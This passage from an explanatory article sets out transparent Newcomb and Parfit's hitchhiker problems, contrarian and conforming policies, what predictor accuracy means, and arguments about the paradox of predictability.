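# Predictions shown to the agent in transparent Newcomb and Parfit's hitchhiker problems

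## Newcomb's problem, and what changes when the prediction is shown

The transparent Newcomb problem and Parfit's hitchhiker are thought experiments in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose when the outcome is uncertain. In both, someone predicts what the agent will do and arranges her situation based on that prediction, and she learns the prediction while she can still act against it. Philosophers disagree about what she should do. Some also doubt that the problems are well defined, since an agent who knows the prediction seems free to make it false. Both are closely related to an older problem, Newcomb's problem, in which the prediction stays hidden.

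The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and she keeps the money in whatever she takes. Before she came in, a predictor forecast her choice. If it predicted that she would take only the opaque box, it put the $1,000,000 there. Otherwise, it left that box empty. The predictor has been right 99% of the time, and the agent knows all of this.

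Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use these sums and this percentage in *Functional Decision Theory*, and they have become more or less standard. In Nozick's original version, both boxes were opaque, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. His agent had "enormous confidence" in the predictor, where later writers give a figure. The predictor need not be supernatural. In the most recent full treatment of the problem, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), the statistician Radford Neal stipulates that the predictor cannot see the future and has to base its prediction on examining the agent and perhaps her history.

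The case for taking both boxes is that their contents are already fixed. If the million is in the opaque box, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking the opaque box alone yields $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both yields $1,000 and taking the opaque box alone yields nothing. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more in either case, so decision theorists say it "dominates" one-boxing.

The case for taking one box starts from the predictor's record. Of the people who take only the opaque box, 99% find the million, so they leave with $990,000 on average. Of the people who take both, 99% find the opaque box empty, so their average is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. The article *Causal Decision Theory* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the problem as a conflict between two principles, dominance and expected utility (the average value of an act's outcomes, weighted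 by their probabilities). The conflict arises even if the predictor is barely more accurate than a coin flip. If R is the chance that the predictor is right, one-boxing has the higher average whenever R × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, which Neal simplifies to R > 0.5005. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes at 60% accuracy, but Neal thinks many people would still take one.

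Both sides can accept each other's arithmetic because they are computing different averages. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, distinguishes the two in statistical notation. E(U | A = a) is the average payoff U among agents who actually perform act a. E(U(a)) is the average payoff if something from outside made every agent perform a. Such an intervention would not change what is in the boxes, so on the second measure two-boxing is always worth exactly $1,000 more.

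People still disagree about which quantity should guide a choice. Nozick found that people divided almost evenly, and that many on each side thought the other side was silly. The split was still fairly close in a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, in which 39.0% of professional philosophers chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

Decision theorists have built general theories around the two arguments, and have since added a third theory.

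- Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. A follower of CDT takes both boxes, because nothing she does now can put money into the opaque box or take it out.
- Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, given all she has observed. To learn that she had taken one box would be very good news, since the million would then almost certainly be there, so a follower of EDT takes one.
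- Under *functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, an agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models it, including inside the predictor. A follower of FDT also takes one box, since an accurate model of a procedure that ends in one-boxing leads the predictor to fill the box.

### Letting the agent see

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. The sums and the predictor's record stay the same, but she can now tell what was predicted, because the second box contains a million dollars if the predictor expected her to take only that box and nothing if it expected her to take both. Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed a version in 1978 in which the agent opens the opaque box before deciding whether to take the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the version with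 two transparent boxes to Gary Drescher's 2006 book.

She can therefore do the opposite of what was predicted. If she sees a full box, she can take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. If she sees an empty one, she can take only that box and leave with nothing. Either choice makes the predictor wrong. The second costs her $1,000, so few people would make it, though someone might out of spite. The problem for the predictor is that someone could act this way, whether or not it would be wise. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, write that such a predictor either is not accurate after all or does not share its prediction.

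A *visible prediction* is one that the agent learns before she chooses. She can hear it from the predictor or infer it from its results. In the transparent Newcomb problem, she sees what the predictor put in the boxes. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds the agent dying in the desert and takes her to the city only if the driver expects her to pay $1,000 on arrival. Once she is in the city, she knows from her rescue that the driver expected her to pay, but she can still refuse.

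An agent can also work out the prediction, even when the box is opaque. In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) set the ordinary Newcomb problem in a television game show. An oracle named Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, interviews each contestant before the boxes come out. The second contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and Cassandra asked her only whether she studied philosophy. Her classmates in the audience have just scoffed at the first contestant for taking one box. She takes both and finds the opaque box empty. Neal objects that this contestant is no longer facing Newcomb's problem. She knows what Cassandra asked and that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can deduce that the opaque box is empty before she chooses.

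Showing the agent the prediction changes the causal structure of the problem. In the standard version, the prediction and the choice are correlated because both come from the agent's disposition to choose one way or the other. The prediction doesn't influence the choice, since the agent would have chosen the same way if someone had secretly swapped the contents of the opaque box. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) draws such problems as diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, and its diagram for the transparent version has one extra arrow, from the prediction to the agent's decision. This arrow creates the difficulty. A predictor that hides its prediction can work out what the agent will do and then act on the answer, but it can't take those steps in that order if the agent will see the prediction, because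 what she will do may depend on which prediction she sees. Neal mentions this influence of the prediction on the choice when he calls the transparent scenarios "not entirely coherent".

### Acts and policies

In ordinary talk, "what the agent will do" can mean either her act or her policy. An *act* is what she does on the one occasion that occurs, such as taking one box. A *policy* is the full list of what she would do for each thing she might see. Yudkowsky and Soares equivalently define policies as mappings from observations to actions.

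In the standard problem, every agent sees the same thing, $1,000 and a closed box, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. With transparent boxes, she might see either of two things and can respond to each with either of two acts, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 policies.

| Policy | If the second box is full | If the second box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Always one box | takes one box | takes one box |
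| Always both | takes both | takes both |
| Conforming | takes one box | takes both |
| Contrarian | takes both | takes one box |

The conforming agent acts in line with the prediction she is shown, and the contrarian does the opposite. Viger and colleagues list the same four types under slightly different names, calling the conformer a "cooperative responder" and the contrarian a "defier".

Only one column of the table occurs in any given case. Suppose the box is full and the agent takes only that box. She may be someone who always takes one box, or she may be a conformer who would have taken both had the box been empty. Observing her on this occasion can't show which, so a correct forecast of her act can still leave half of her policy unknown.

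The policies also differ in which forecasts of the agent's act can be correct. If an agent always takes one box, or always takes both, one forecast is right and the other wrong, as in the standard problem. A conformer does whatever is forecast, so the predictor can make either forecast and be right. A contrarian does the opposite, so any forecast she sees before acting will be wrong. Her policy is still as definite and as easy to state as the other three, so a predictor could know it even though it can't show her a correct forecast of whether she will take one box or two.

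### What "reliable" can mean

Writers on these problems call the predictor "reliable" or "accurate", by which they can mean at least three different things. The differences seldom matter much when the prediction is hidden. Once the agent can see it, whether the problem makes sense at all depends on which meaning the writer intends.

The stated claim is usually that the predictor has been right in 99% of previous cases. Such a record is weak evidence by itself. It could be luck, and Viger and colleagues, who favour one-boxing, concede that the agent should take both boxes if the predictor has merely been lucky. The record could also reflect how most people choose more than the predictor's skill. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor that forecasts two boxes for everybody is right 99% of the time but wrong about every one-boxer. Neal rules this out by requiring the same success rate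 among people who take one box as among people who take two.

Neal adds the further condition that nothing the agent knows about herself should give her reason to think the predictor's general accuracy rate does not apply to her. To show how this condition can fail, he changes the game show so that the philosophy student has only just begun her studies, after a career in military intelligence, and has not heard what her classmates think. She can no longer deduce the forecast, but she may reason that Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students and still have no skill at predicting former intelligence officers. Neal observes that an agent can easily suspect she is one of the exceptions when the predictor is 90% accurate, and that such a suspicion is much harder to hold at 99.99%.

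A far stronger claim is *accuracy for every possible agent*, which means the predictor would be right about anyone who might walk in, whatever her policy. If the box is opaque and we leave aside agents who toss coins, this claim is at least consistent. There are only two policies, and a predictor that could detect an agent's policy would be right about both kinds of agent. The claim is inconsistent if the box is transparent and the predictor forecasts the act, because the contrarian is a possible agent and any forecast about her would be wrong.

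The remaining claim is *accuracy for the agents actually met*, meaning the people who turn up to play. It can hold even if contrarians are possible, as long as few of them play. In the body of their paper, Viger and colleagues treat the contrarian as proof that the look-first game contradicts its own description, since Cassandra is supposed to be right 99% of the time but can never be right about her. In a footnote they allow for a repair, which is to stipulate that contrarians are rare enough for Cassandra's overall success rate to stay very high. If a share c of the players are contrarians, a predictor that forecasts acts and shows its forecasts can be right at most 1 − c of the time. With one contrarian in a hundred players, it can be right 99% of the time only if it makes no other mistakes. With one in ten, it can be right at most 90% of the time.

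A success rate reached in this way depends on the mix of players as much as on the predictor, and not every player can apply it to herself. The former intelligence officer could only suspect that she was an exception. A contrarian who knows her own policy can be certain that she is one, because the predictor's success rate with her is zero, whatever it is with everyone else.

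## Transparent boxes when the predictor forecasts the choice itself

The simplest transparent Newcomb problem makes the second box transparent and changes nothing else. As in the standard problem, the predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it forecasts that the agent will in fact take one box. This is the *act-based rule*. It works well for some agents, but for others it does not determine the outcome, and the predictor cannot be right about a contrarian, who does the opposite of what it forecasts.

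Early writers rarely spelled out the rule that the predictor fills the box according to the choice it forecasts. Gibbard and Harper's version appears in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, which they had already circulated as a discussion paper in 1976. Greene (2018) quotes the passage in *Success-First Decision Theories*. It introduces the case as a variant on Newcomb's story, so the natural reading is that the predictor fills the box as it does in that story. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, restates their case with two transparent boxes and makes the rule explicit. Gallow (2019), in *Riches and Rationality*, applies the rule to a game show with two transparent cups. The right cup always holds $10, and the left cup holds $100 if the show's predictor expected the contestant to take only that cup.

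MacDermott and colleagues also attribute the act-based rule to the philosophers David Gauthier and Frank Arntzenius. The attribution to Arntzenius takes some interpretation. The boxes in *No Regrets* (Arntzenius, 2007) hold $10 and $1, and the predictor "still rewards" people who take only the first box even after seeing what is in both. The predictor could be forecasting what they will do or how they would respond to a full box. Arntzenius didn't need to specify which, because he was comparing people who take both boxes whatever they see with people he calls insane, who see the $10 and leave the $1 behind. Greene warns that "transparency" in Gauthier's 1986 discussion means that others can predict the agent, not that she can see into the boxes.

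### Checking each forecast

Since the agent's choice may depend on what she sees, the predictor has to test each possible forecast. If it forecast one box, it would fill the second box, so it checks whether the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. If it forecast both boxes, it would leave the second one empty, so it checks whether she would take both on seeing that. A forecast that comes true when the agent sees it is called a *self-consistent prediction*, or fixed point. With two forecasts and four policies, there are eight cases.

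| Policy | Forecast "one box", box full | Forecast "both", box empty | What she wins if the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | true | false | $1,000,000 |
| Always both | false | true | $1,000 |
| Conforming | true | true | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Contrarian | false | false | no forecast is right |

If an agent always takes one box, or always takes both, only one forecast is self-consistent, and the act-based rule determines what goes in the second box. Gibbard, Harper and Arntzenius cared about these agents because they wanted to show that followers of EDT, who get rich in the standard problem, end up as poor as followers of CDT when they can see into the boxes. Followers of both theories take both boxes whatever they see, so an accurate predictor leaves the second box empty.

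The conforming policy is less unusual than it may look. Many people would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million, out of respect for the predictor's record, but would surely take it if the million were missing. An agent who always takes one box has to leave the $1,000 even when the box is empty. MacDermott and colleagues assume the conforming policy when they calculate what a committed one-boxer can expect to win. Their figure of $990,010 includes a 1% chance that the box is empty and she takes the $1,000. Their predictor follows a different rule, under which such an agent causes no difficulty. Under the act-based rule, a predictor could leave her box empty every time without ever making a mistake.

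### When both forecasts would come true

When readers of a manuscript on decision theory argued about this in an online forum, one compared the conforming policy to "tit for tat", the strategy of cooperating with whoever cooperates with you. An agent playing tit for tat takes one box if the predictor has "cooperated" by filling it and takes both if it has not. The reader objected that either forecast would be correct, so the predictor needs some further criterion for choosing between them, which the problem description doesn't supply. The outcome then depends on something other than the agent's decision, and the problem is not well defined.

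Another participant replied that a predictor needs only one self-fulfilling prediction and, if there are several, can pick any of them. On this view, the real problem is agents who do the opposite of what is forecast, since any prediction about them will be wrong. Someone else thought the predictor would obviously never fill the box for tit for tat, because it would see that the agent was going to base her choice on the box. The original reader still held that a single policy with no determinate outcome was enough to make the point.

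The complaint seems correct. The story is consistent when a conformer plays, but it doesn't specify which forecast the predictor makes when either would come true. Meacham fills this gap in a footnote by assuming that the predictor is stingy and leaves the box empty whenever the agent would go along with either forecast. The forum participant who thought the answer was obvious had made the same assumption without stating it. A generous predictor, which fills the box whenever it can do so and still be right, would fit the act-based rule equally well and be just as accurate.

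A conformer gets $999,000 more from a generous predictor than from a stingy one. Contrarians aside, the assumption about the predictor also determines which half of an agent's policy matters. A generous predictor fills the box for conformers and for agents who always take one box, and these are the agents who would take one box on seeing it full. A stingy predictor fills the box only for agents who always take one box, and only they would take one box on seeing it empty. So the generous predictor in effect responds to what the agent would do with a full box, as in Drescher's version of the problem, while Meacham's stingy predictor responds to what she would do with an empty one. To get the million from the stingy predictor, an agent must be disposed to take only the opaque box even if she sees that it is empty, and so leave with nothing.

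She can't work out which kind of predictor she faces from its past record, because both kinds are right about everyone except contrarians. She would have to know how earlier conformers fared, and she could identify them only if she knew what people would have done had the box's contents been different.

### How accurate the predictor can be

So far every agent has had a fixed response to each box, but real people are less definite. Suppose that, given everything the predictor knows about her, the agent takes one box with probability *a* if she sees a full box and with probability *b* if she sees an empty one. If the predictor forecasts that she will take one box, it has to fill the box, and it is right with probability *a*. If it forecasts that she will take both, it has to leave the box empty, and it is right with probability 1 − *b*. It has no other options, so it cannot be right more often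 than the larger of *a* and 1 − *b*.

Tossing a coin does not help. If the predictor fills the box with probability *x*, it is right with probability

*x* × *a* + (1 − *x*) × (1 − *b*).

This is a weighted average of *a* and 1 − *b*, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. Suppose an agent tends to do the opposite of what is predicted, with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.8. The predictor is right 30% of the time if it always fills her box, 20% if it never does, and 25% if it decides by tossing a fair coin.

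With an opaque box, the agent cannot respond to the contents, so *a* and *b* are equal. Either *a* or 1 − *a* is at least a half, so a predictor that knows the agent's probabilities and hides its forecast can always be right at least half the time. The hardest agent to predict is then one who tosses a fair coin. This guarantee no longer holds when the predictor shows its forecast. An agent with *a* below a half and *b* above a half is harder to predict than a coin toss, and the predictor can never be right about a full contrarian, who has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.

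Lowering the required accuracy to 99%, the usual figure in Newcomb's problem, doesn't help, because a contrarian makes the predictor wrong every time. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the problem arises even without any claim about causes. A contrarian also falsifies the purely correlational claim that, in 99% of cases each, the predictor has filled the box when the agent takes only that one and left it empty when she takes both. Gallow defines a "reliable" predictor in the same way, with 90% in place of 99%. A predictor that meets both conditions is right 90% of the time overall, so the limit on *a* and 1 − *b* applies to it.

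The difficulty appears as a loop in their diagrams because the act-based rule requires the prediction to depend on the decision, and the transparent box makes the decision depend on the prediction. The kind of causal diagram they use cannot contain a loop.

Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in an online reference work, states the same conclusion more strongly, saying that no predictor can follow the act-based rule for every possible agent. A predictor could in fact follow the rule with a contrarian by making a forecast and filling the box to match, but the forecast would be wrong. A repair therefore has to weaken the accuracy claim, restrict the agents, or change what the predictor announces.

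For a whole population, the best possible accuracy is the average of the individual limits. The 1 − *c* limit for a share *c* of contrarians is the special case in which everyone else is perfectly predictable. Suppose 40 of 100 players always take one box, 40 always take both, 10 toss a fair coin and 10 are contrarians. A predictor that can tell them apart will be right about the 80 players with fixed choices and, on average, 5 of the coin-tossers, which gives the population's limit of 85%. A predictor that cannot tell them apart will be right only 45% of the time on average, whether it fills the box for everybody or for nobody.

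### Keeping contrarians out of the game

Meacham's solution is to exclude agents whose dispositions make a correct prediction impossible, such as those who follow the contrarian policy. Followers of CDT and EDT are both still eligible, so the exclusion does not weaken his argument, which compares how rich the two groups become.

He uses the same device for a betting problem of Arntzenius's, in which the visible prediction is about whether the agent will succeed, not what she will do. The Yankees win 90% of their baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. Arntzenius argued that a follower of EDT will bet on the Red Sox every time, because whichever announcement she hears, that bet leaves her a dollar better off. Over ten games she can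 expect to lose $7, while a follower of CDT who ignores the announcements and bets on the Yankees can expect to gain $7.

Meacham noticed that this story also needs an exclusion clause. He bars anyone who would bet on the Red Sox if told she will win her bet and on the Yankees if told she will lose it. When the Yankees are about to win the game, neither prediction can be true, because she backs the Red Sox and loses if told she will win, and backs the Yankees and wins if told she will lose. When the Red Sox are about to win, either prediction would come true. The same policy therefore makes her a contrarian in about nine games out of ten and a conformer in the tenth. The reverse policy would make her a conformer in the nine games and a contrarian in the tenth. Meacham mentions only the first policy, as an example, but the organisers would have to bar both for the predictor to be perfect.

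Barring contrarians makes the story consistent, but whoever enforces the ban must know how each candidate would respond to a full box and to an empty one. A predictor with that much information does not need to base its decision on a forecast of the choice itself. It could fill the box according to one of the candidate's two responses and let everyone play.

Read literally, Meacham's clause excludes only agents about whom a correct prediction is impossible. An agent who takes one box 1% of the time when she sees it full and 99% of the time when she sees it empty would still be allowed to play, though the predictor could be right about her at most 1% of the time. To guarantee 99% accuracy for each player, the organisers would have to turn away everyone whom the predictor can't predict with at least 99% accuracy, including anyone who decides by tossing a coin.

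If the predictor is infallible, the ban affects deliberation too. An agent who has passed the entrance test and sees a full box is certain to take only that box, so when she considers taking both, the description of her situation already rules that out. Arbital's version avoids this by stipulating that the predictor could be wrong next time. It has been right in a couple of dozen games but not in a thousand, or it is right 99% of the time but not 99.9%. Meacham's predictor is only "nearly infallible", so it could also be wrong.

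### Relying on the players who turn up

In a footnote, Viger and colleagues allow contrarians to be rare, which is a simpler fix because nobody has to screen the players beforehand.

This repair is weak because a good record is poor evidence about people who have not played. Suppose Arbital's couple of dozen games were 24, and the predictor got them all right. If one player in 20 were a contrarian, there would still be about a 29% chance that none had turned up, and if one in 10 were, about an 8% chance. A perfect run of that length is therefore weak evidence that contrarians are rare, and no evidence that the predictor could predict a contrarian's choice correctly.

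It also matters why contrarians are rare. They may be rare because the policy costs money, but whether it does on average depends on what the predictor does when any forecast it makes will be wrong, and the act-based rule does not specify this. If the predictor leaves a contrarian's box empty, she gets nothing. If it fills the box, she takes both and gets $1,001,000, more than any other policy can earn from a correct forecast. If it fills her box with probability *x*, she wins *x* × $1,001,000 on average. When *x* is at least one in a thousand, that is more than the $1,000 won by someone who always takes both boxes.

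If a predictor is even slightly generous to contrarians, people who would otherwise always take both boxes have a reason to become contrarians, provided they can convince it that they would really leave the thousand behind. A predictor with a good record would then attract players who could ruin that record. To keep its record, the predictor must be stingy with contrarians every time, or nearly every time.

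### Announcing odds instead of an act

A predictor might cope with a contrary agent by announcing a probability that she will take one box, just as a weather forecaster who is unsure of rain can announce a 60% chance of it. Long before anyone made Newcomb's boxes transparent, economists and political scientists asked whether a public forecast can be correct when people react to it. In 1954 Herbert Simon asked this about election forecasts, which might lead some voters to join the likely winner (a "bandwagon" effect) and others to rally to the likely loser (an "underdog" effect). Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked it the same year about predictions of social events such as price movements. All three concluded that people's reactions do not by themselves make a correct public forecast impossible.

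In their argument, *p* is the announced probability, or the announced share of a crowd, and *f*(*p*) is the probability or share that results once people have heard the announcement. The forecast comes true if *f*(*p*) = *p*. Because *f*(*p*) always lies between 0 and 1, the difference *f*(*p*) − *p* is at least 0 when *p* is 0 and at most 0 when *p* is 1. If *f* is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, the difference must be zero for some *p* from 0 to 1, and a forecast of that *p* comes true. This is the simplest case of a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which covers any number of quantities at once. The forecaster still has to know *f*, that is, how people will react.

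Suppose an agent takes one box with probability *f*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p* when the predictor announces a probability *p* that she will. If it announces 0%, she takes one box 90% of the time, and if it announces 100%, she does so 40% of the time. The announced probability matches her actual probability only when 0.9 − 0.5*p* = *p*, which gives *p* = 0.6, or 60%.

The argument guarantees at least one such number, but there may be several. If an agent takes one box when she hears a figure of 50% or more and both when she hears less, an announcement of either 0% or 100% would come true. The predictor then has to choose between two fixed points, as it does with the conformer.

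There may also be no accurate forecast if the agent's response jumps as the announced figure changes. Suppose a contrarian hears a forecast of the probability that she will take one box, and takes one box if it is below 50% and both if it is 50% or more. Her choice is certain once she hears the figure, so only 0% or 100% could be accurate, but she takes one box on hearing 0% and both on hearing 100%. For some forecast to be accurate, her probability of taking one box would have to change continuously with the announced figure, so that on hearing 50% she was equally likely to take one box or both. An individual who reads a number and applies a rule need not respond that way.

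An announced prediction can come true much more easily for a crowd of contrarians than for a single one. Suppose each of 1,000 contrarians takes one box only if the announced share of one-boxers is below a personal threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If the predictor announces a share *p*, the people with thresholds above *p* take one box, which is a share of 1 − *p*. An announcement of 50% therefore comes true, to within a person or so, even though each person's response jumps suddenly at her threshold. The predictor can even forecast every individual choice correctly, as long as it publishes only the total. An election forecast is also a forecast of a total, so Simon's assumption of continuity is reasonable for a large electorate but much less so for a single agent facing two boxes.

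An announcement of odds also succeeds in a weaker sense than a forecast of an act. When the predictor tells the agent with *f*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p* that she has a 60% chance of taking one box, the figure is correct over many repetitions. But if someone asks the predictor which choice she will make this time, and it keeps its answer from her, it can be right at most 60% of the time.

A transparent box cannot display 60%. A full box means that the predictor expects the agent to take one box, and an empty box means that the predictor expects her to take both. If she treats these as announcements of a 100% and a 0% chance that she takes one box, then *a* = *f*(1) = 0.4 and *b* = *f*(0) = 0.9. The predictor can then be right about her at most 40% of the time, which is the larger of *a* and 1 − *b*, even though a true announcement of odds exists.

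The predictor does worse if it fills the box 60% of the time. She then sees a full box on 60% of occasions and takes only that box on 40% of those, so the predictor correctly forecasts one-boxing on 24% of all occasions. She sees an empty box on the other 40% and takes both boxes on a tenth of those, so it correctly forecasts two-boxing on another 4%. The predictor is right 28% of the time. Someone who looked only at the totals would still think it had done well, because the box is full on 60% of occasions and she also takes one box on 60% of occasions (24% when it is full and 36% when it is empty).

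The predictor could display a 60% probability that the agent takes one box by putting $600,000 in the box. If her probability of taking one box after seeing the amount changed smoothly with the amount, some amount would match it. But this would be a different game, because she would be choosing between different sums of money than when the box holds either a million dollars or nothing.

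## A machine built to do the opposite of what it is told

A contrarian can be a machine. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red lamp and a green one. Someone enters a forecast of which lamp the box will light, and the box lights the other. In Syrakos's (2024) version, in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, the forecaster presses a red or a green button, and each button switches on the lamp of the other colour. Syrakos also writes the device as a short computer program that takes the user's prediction, "true" or "false", and prints the opposite.

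The box follows the contrarian policy, with lamps in place of Newcomb's boxes, so every forecast entered into it turns out false. Anyone who looks at the wiring can see exactly how the box will respond to each button, so we can't attribute the false forecasts to free will or indecision, as we might with a human contrarian.

The box seems to conflict with *determinism*, the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every later time. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Suppose this intelligence has to enter its forecast of what the box will do into the box. The forecast should be right because the intelligence knows everything relevant, but it will be wrong because the box does the opposite of whatever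 is entered. Philosophers call this the *paradox of predictability*, and they agree that the forecast fails but disagree about why.

Their disagreement also bears on the ordinary Newcomb problem. If some deterministic choices are unpredictable in principle, a predictor could fail even when it hides its forecast in a closed box. If prediction fails only because the forecast is announced, the problem does not arise when the forecast is hidden.

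### Scriven's argument

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued for the more ambitious conclusion that some choices cannot be predicted correctly even in secret. He wrote, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." He thought it unsurprising that people can falsify a forecast they have heard, since the forecaster could have kept quiet. His chooser hears nothing and works out the forecast for herself, so, he argued, keeping quiet would not make a correct forecast possible.

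His predictor has information about the chooser, including any general laws that help predict her behaviour. The argument has three premises.

1. The chooser picks rationally between two or more options. She is able to take any of them and must take one.
2. She is "contrapredictive", meaning that she wants to falsify the forecast more than she wants any particular option. More exactly, the value to her of surprising the predictor exceeds the gap between her best and worst options. If one option is worth $5 to her and the other $3, surprise must be worth more than $2.
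3. She knows what information the predictor has, and she can work out everything it implies about her choice before she has to choose.

Suppose the information implies that she will take a certain option, and she does take it. The third premise implies that she can derive the same forecast, and the first two imply that she will then take a different option, which contradicts the supposition. The information must therefore either contain a falsehood or imply no forecast of her choice. The predictor can still guess, but Scriven does not count a guess as a rational prediction.

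Telling the predictor that the agent is contrary does not help, because the agent knows that the predictor knows it. Scriven compares his result to Gödel's theorem in logic, which shows that every system of a certain kind has some unprovable formula, but does not identify one formula that is unprovable in every system. Similarly, each addition to the predictor's knowledge makes some new predictions possible and others impossible.

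One might object that the first premise begs the question, since a chooser might be unable to do the opposite of what she is told if someone knew everything about her. Scriven replies with an experiment. Someone guesses at random whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns the other way. An omniscient predictor would also have had to say either "left" or "right", so each guess has a one in two chance of matching what it would have said. The chance that none of ten guesses matches is 1 in 1,024, yet Scriven falsifies all ten. This is good evidence that a person can defy even the best forecast once she hears it, but no evidence that she could have worked out the forecast unaided, as the third premise requires.

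Scriven also doubted that published forecasts of crowd behavior are as reliable as Herbert Simon had suggested. Suppose 52 voters in 100 support a candidate, but five of them will desert him if a published forecast predicts that he will win. If the forecast gives him more than 50 votes, he gets 47, and if it gives him 50 or fewer, he gets 52, so no published figure can be correct. His vote drops abruptly once the forecast has him winning, and Scriven thought such jumps plausible in real elections. If only one voter would desert, a forecast of 51 would be correct.

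### Two calculations that cannot both finish

A year later, Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, pointed out that the argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the chooser both have enough computing power. If the predictor has too little, its failure isn't significant, and if the chooser has too little, she can't reproduce the forecast in time to defy it. But how much each needs depends on how much calculating the other does, because the predictor has to allow for all of her calculations and she has to retrace all of its.

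Scriven assumes that there is some pair of amounts with which both could finish. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and find no reason to accept it. It would be false if, for example, working out the result of someone else's calculation always took at least one step more than the original did. For both to finish, the predictor would then need more steps than the chooser, and the chooser more than the predictor, which is impossible. If the predictor can take 1,001 steps and the chooser 1,000, the predictor finishes its forecast and the chooser runs out of time before discovering it. If the numbers are reversed, the predictor runs out of time and has to guess.

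The premise is easy to miss because "both can do enough calculation" has two meanings. For any given predictor, there could be a chooser able to outcalculate it, and for any given chooser, there could be a predictor able to outcalculate her. But Scriven needs a single chooser who could escape every possible predictor, and neither statement shows that such a chooser could exist.

He could try giving the chooser unlimited time. Lewis and Richardson answer that the predictor could then have unlimited time too. If either finished, the other could eventually finish as well, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, neither ever finishes, so the chooser would have to be able to calculate forever, which they do not accept is possible even in principle.

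This objection defeats Scriven's argument as he stated it, but it doesn't apply to the lamp box, which calculates nothing because the forecaster supplies the forecast. Ismael makes this point when she sets aside questions of speed. Even with unlimited time and computing power, the predictor will fail as long as its forecast reaches the box before the lamp lights. Similarly, a contrarian has to outcalculate the predictor if Newcomb's second box is closed, but she needs no computing power to defy it if she can see inside.

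### Forecasts made inside and outside the world

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, restate the puzzle with an announced forecast. One system has to announce, at a fixed time, whether a second system will later choose 0 or 1. The second system receives the forecast and does the opposite. If *P* is the forecast and *A* is the act, the forecast is correct when *P* = *A*, but the second system always makes *A* = not-*P*. A correct forecast would therefore have to satisfy *P* = not-*P*, which has no solution.

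The outcome is still completely determined. Suppose the forecaster's program outputs 0 whenever it can't find a solution. The second system then chooses 1. Anyone who knows the set-up, including the forecaster, can work this out beforehand. But the forecaster can't use this knowledge to predict correctly, because if it output 1 instead, the second system would choose 0.

Rummens and Cuypers attribute the failure to the forecast being a physical event in the world it concerns. They call a predictor *embedded* if it is part of that world and *external* if it observes from outside without affecting anything. For an external observer, the laws and the initial conditions settle both *P* and *A*, and the observer sets its own forecast equal to *A*, which gives three equations for three unknowns. For the embedded predictor, the laws again settle *P* and *A*, but a correct forecast also requires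 *P* = *A*. This adds a third equation without a third unknown, and the two values may not satisfy it. On their account, Scriven saw that the predictor cannot deduce the choice and wrongly inferred that the information does not imply it. In a deterministic world, complete information does imply the choice, even if nobody who has to reveal the result can deduce it correctly.

They also suggest that when an act depends on a forecast of it, there will generally be no self-consistent forecast, and they treat the conforming policy, which they call "fatalist", as an exception. But most possible policies allow at least one self-consistent forecast. With *n* options, each of the *n* possible forecasts can lead to any of *n* acts, so there are *n*ⁿ policies. Of these, (*n* − 1)ⁿ make every forecast false. That is a quarter of them for two options, about 35% for ten, and always less than 37%.

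A successful predictor doesn't have to be outside the world either. A predictor's location matters only because a forecast made inside the world can reach the box. A bystander who sees someone press the red button can confidently predict that the green lamp will light, as long as the bystander's forecast doesn't affect the box. Ismael likewise sees no difficulty in predicting the device when someone else supplies its input. Scriven, who had also considered such third parties, noted that a chooser can falsify at most one fewer predictors than she has options, so if one person predicts red and another predicts green, the box can't make both predictions false.

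### Whether the predictor must be ignorant

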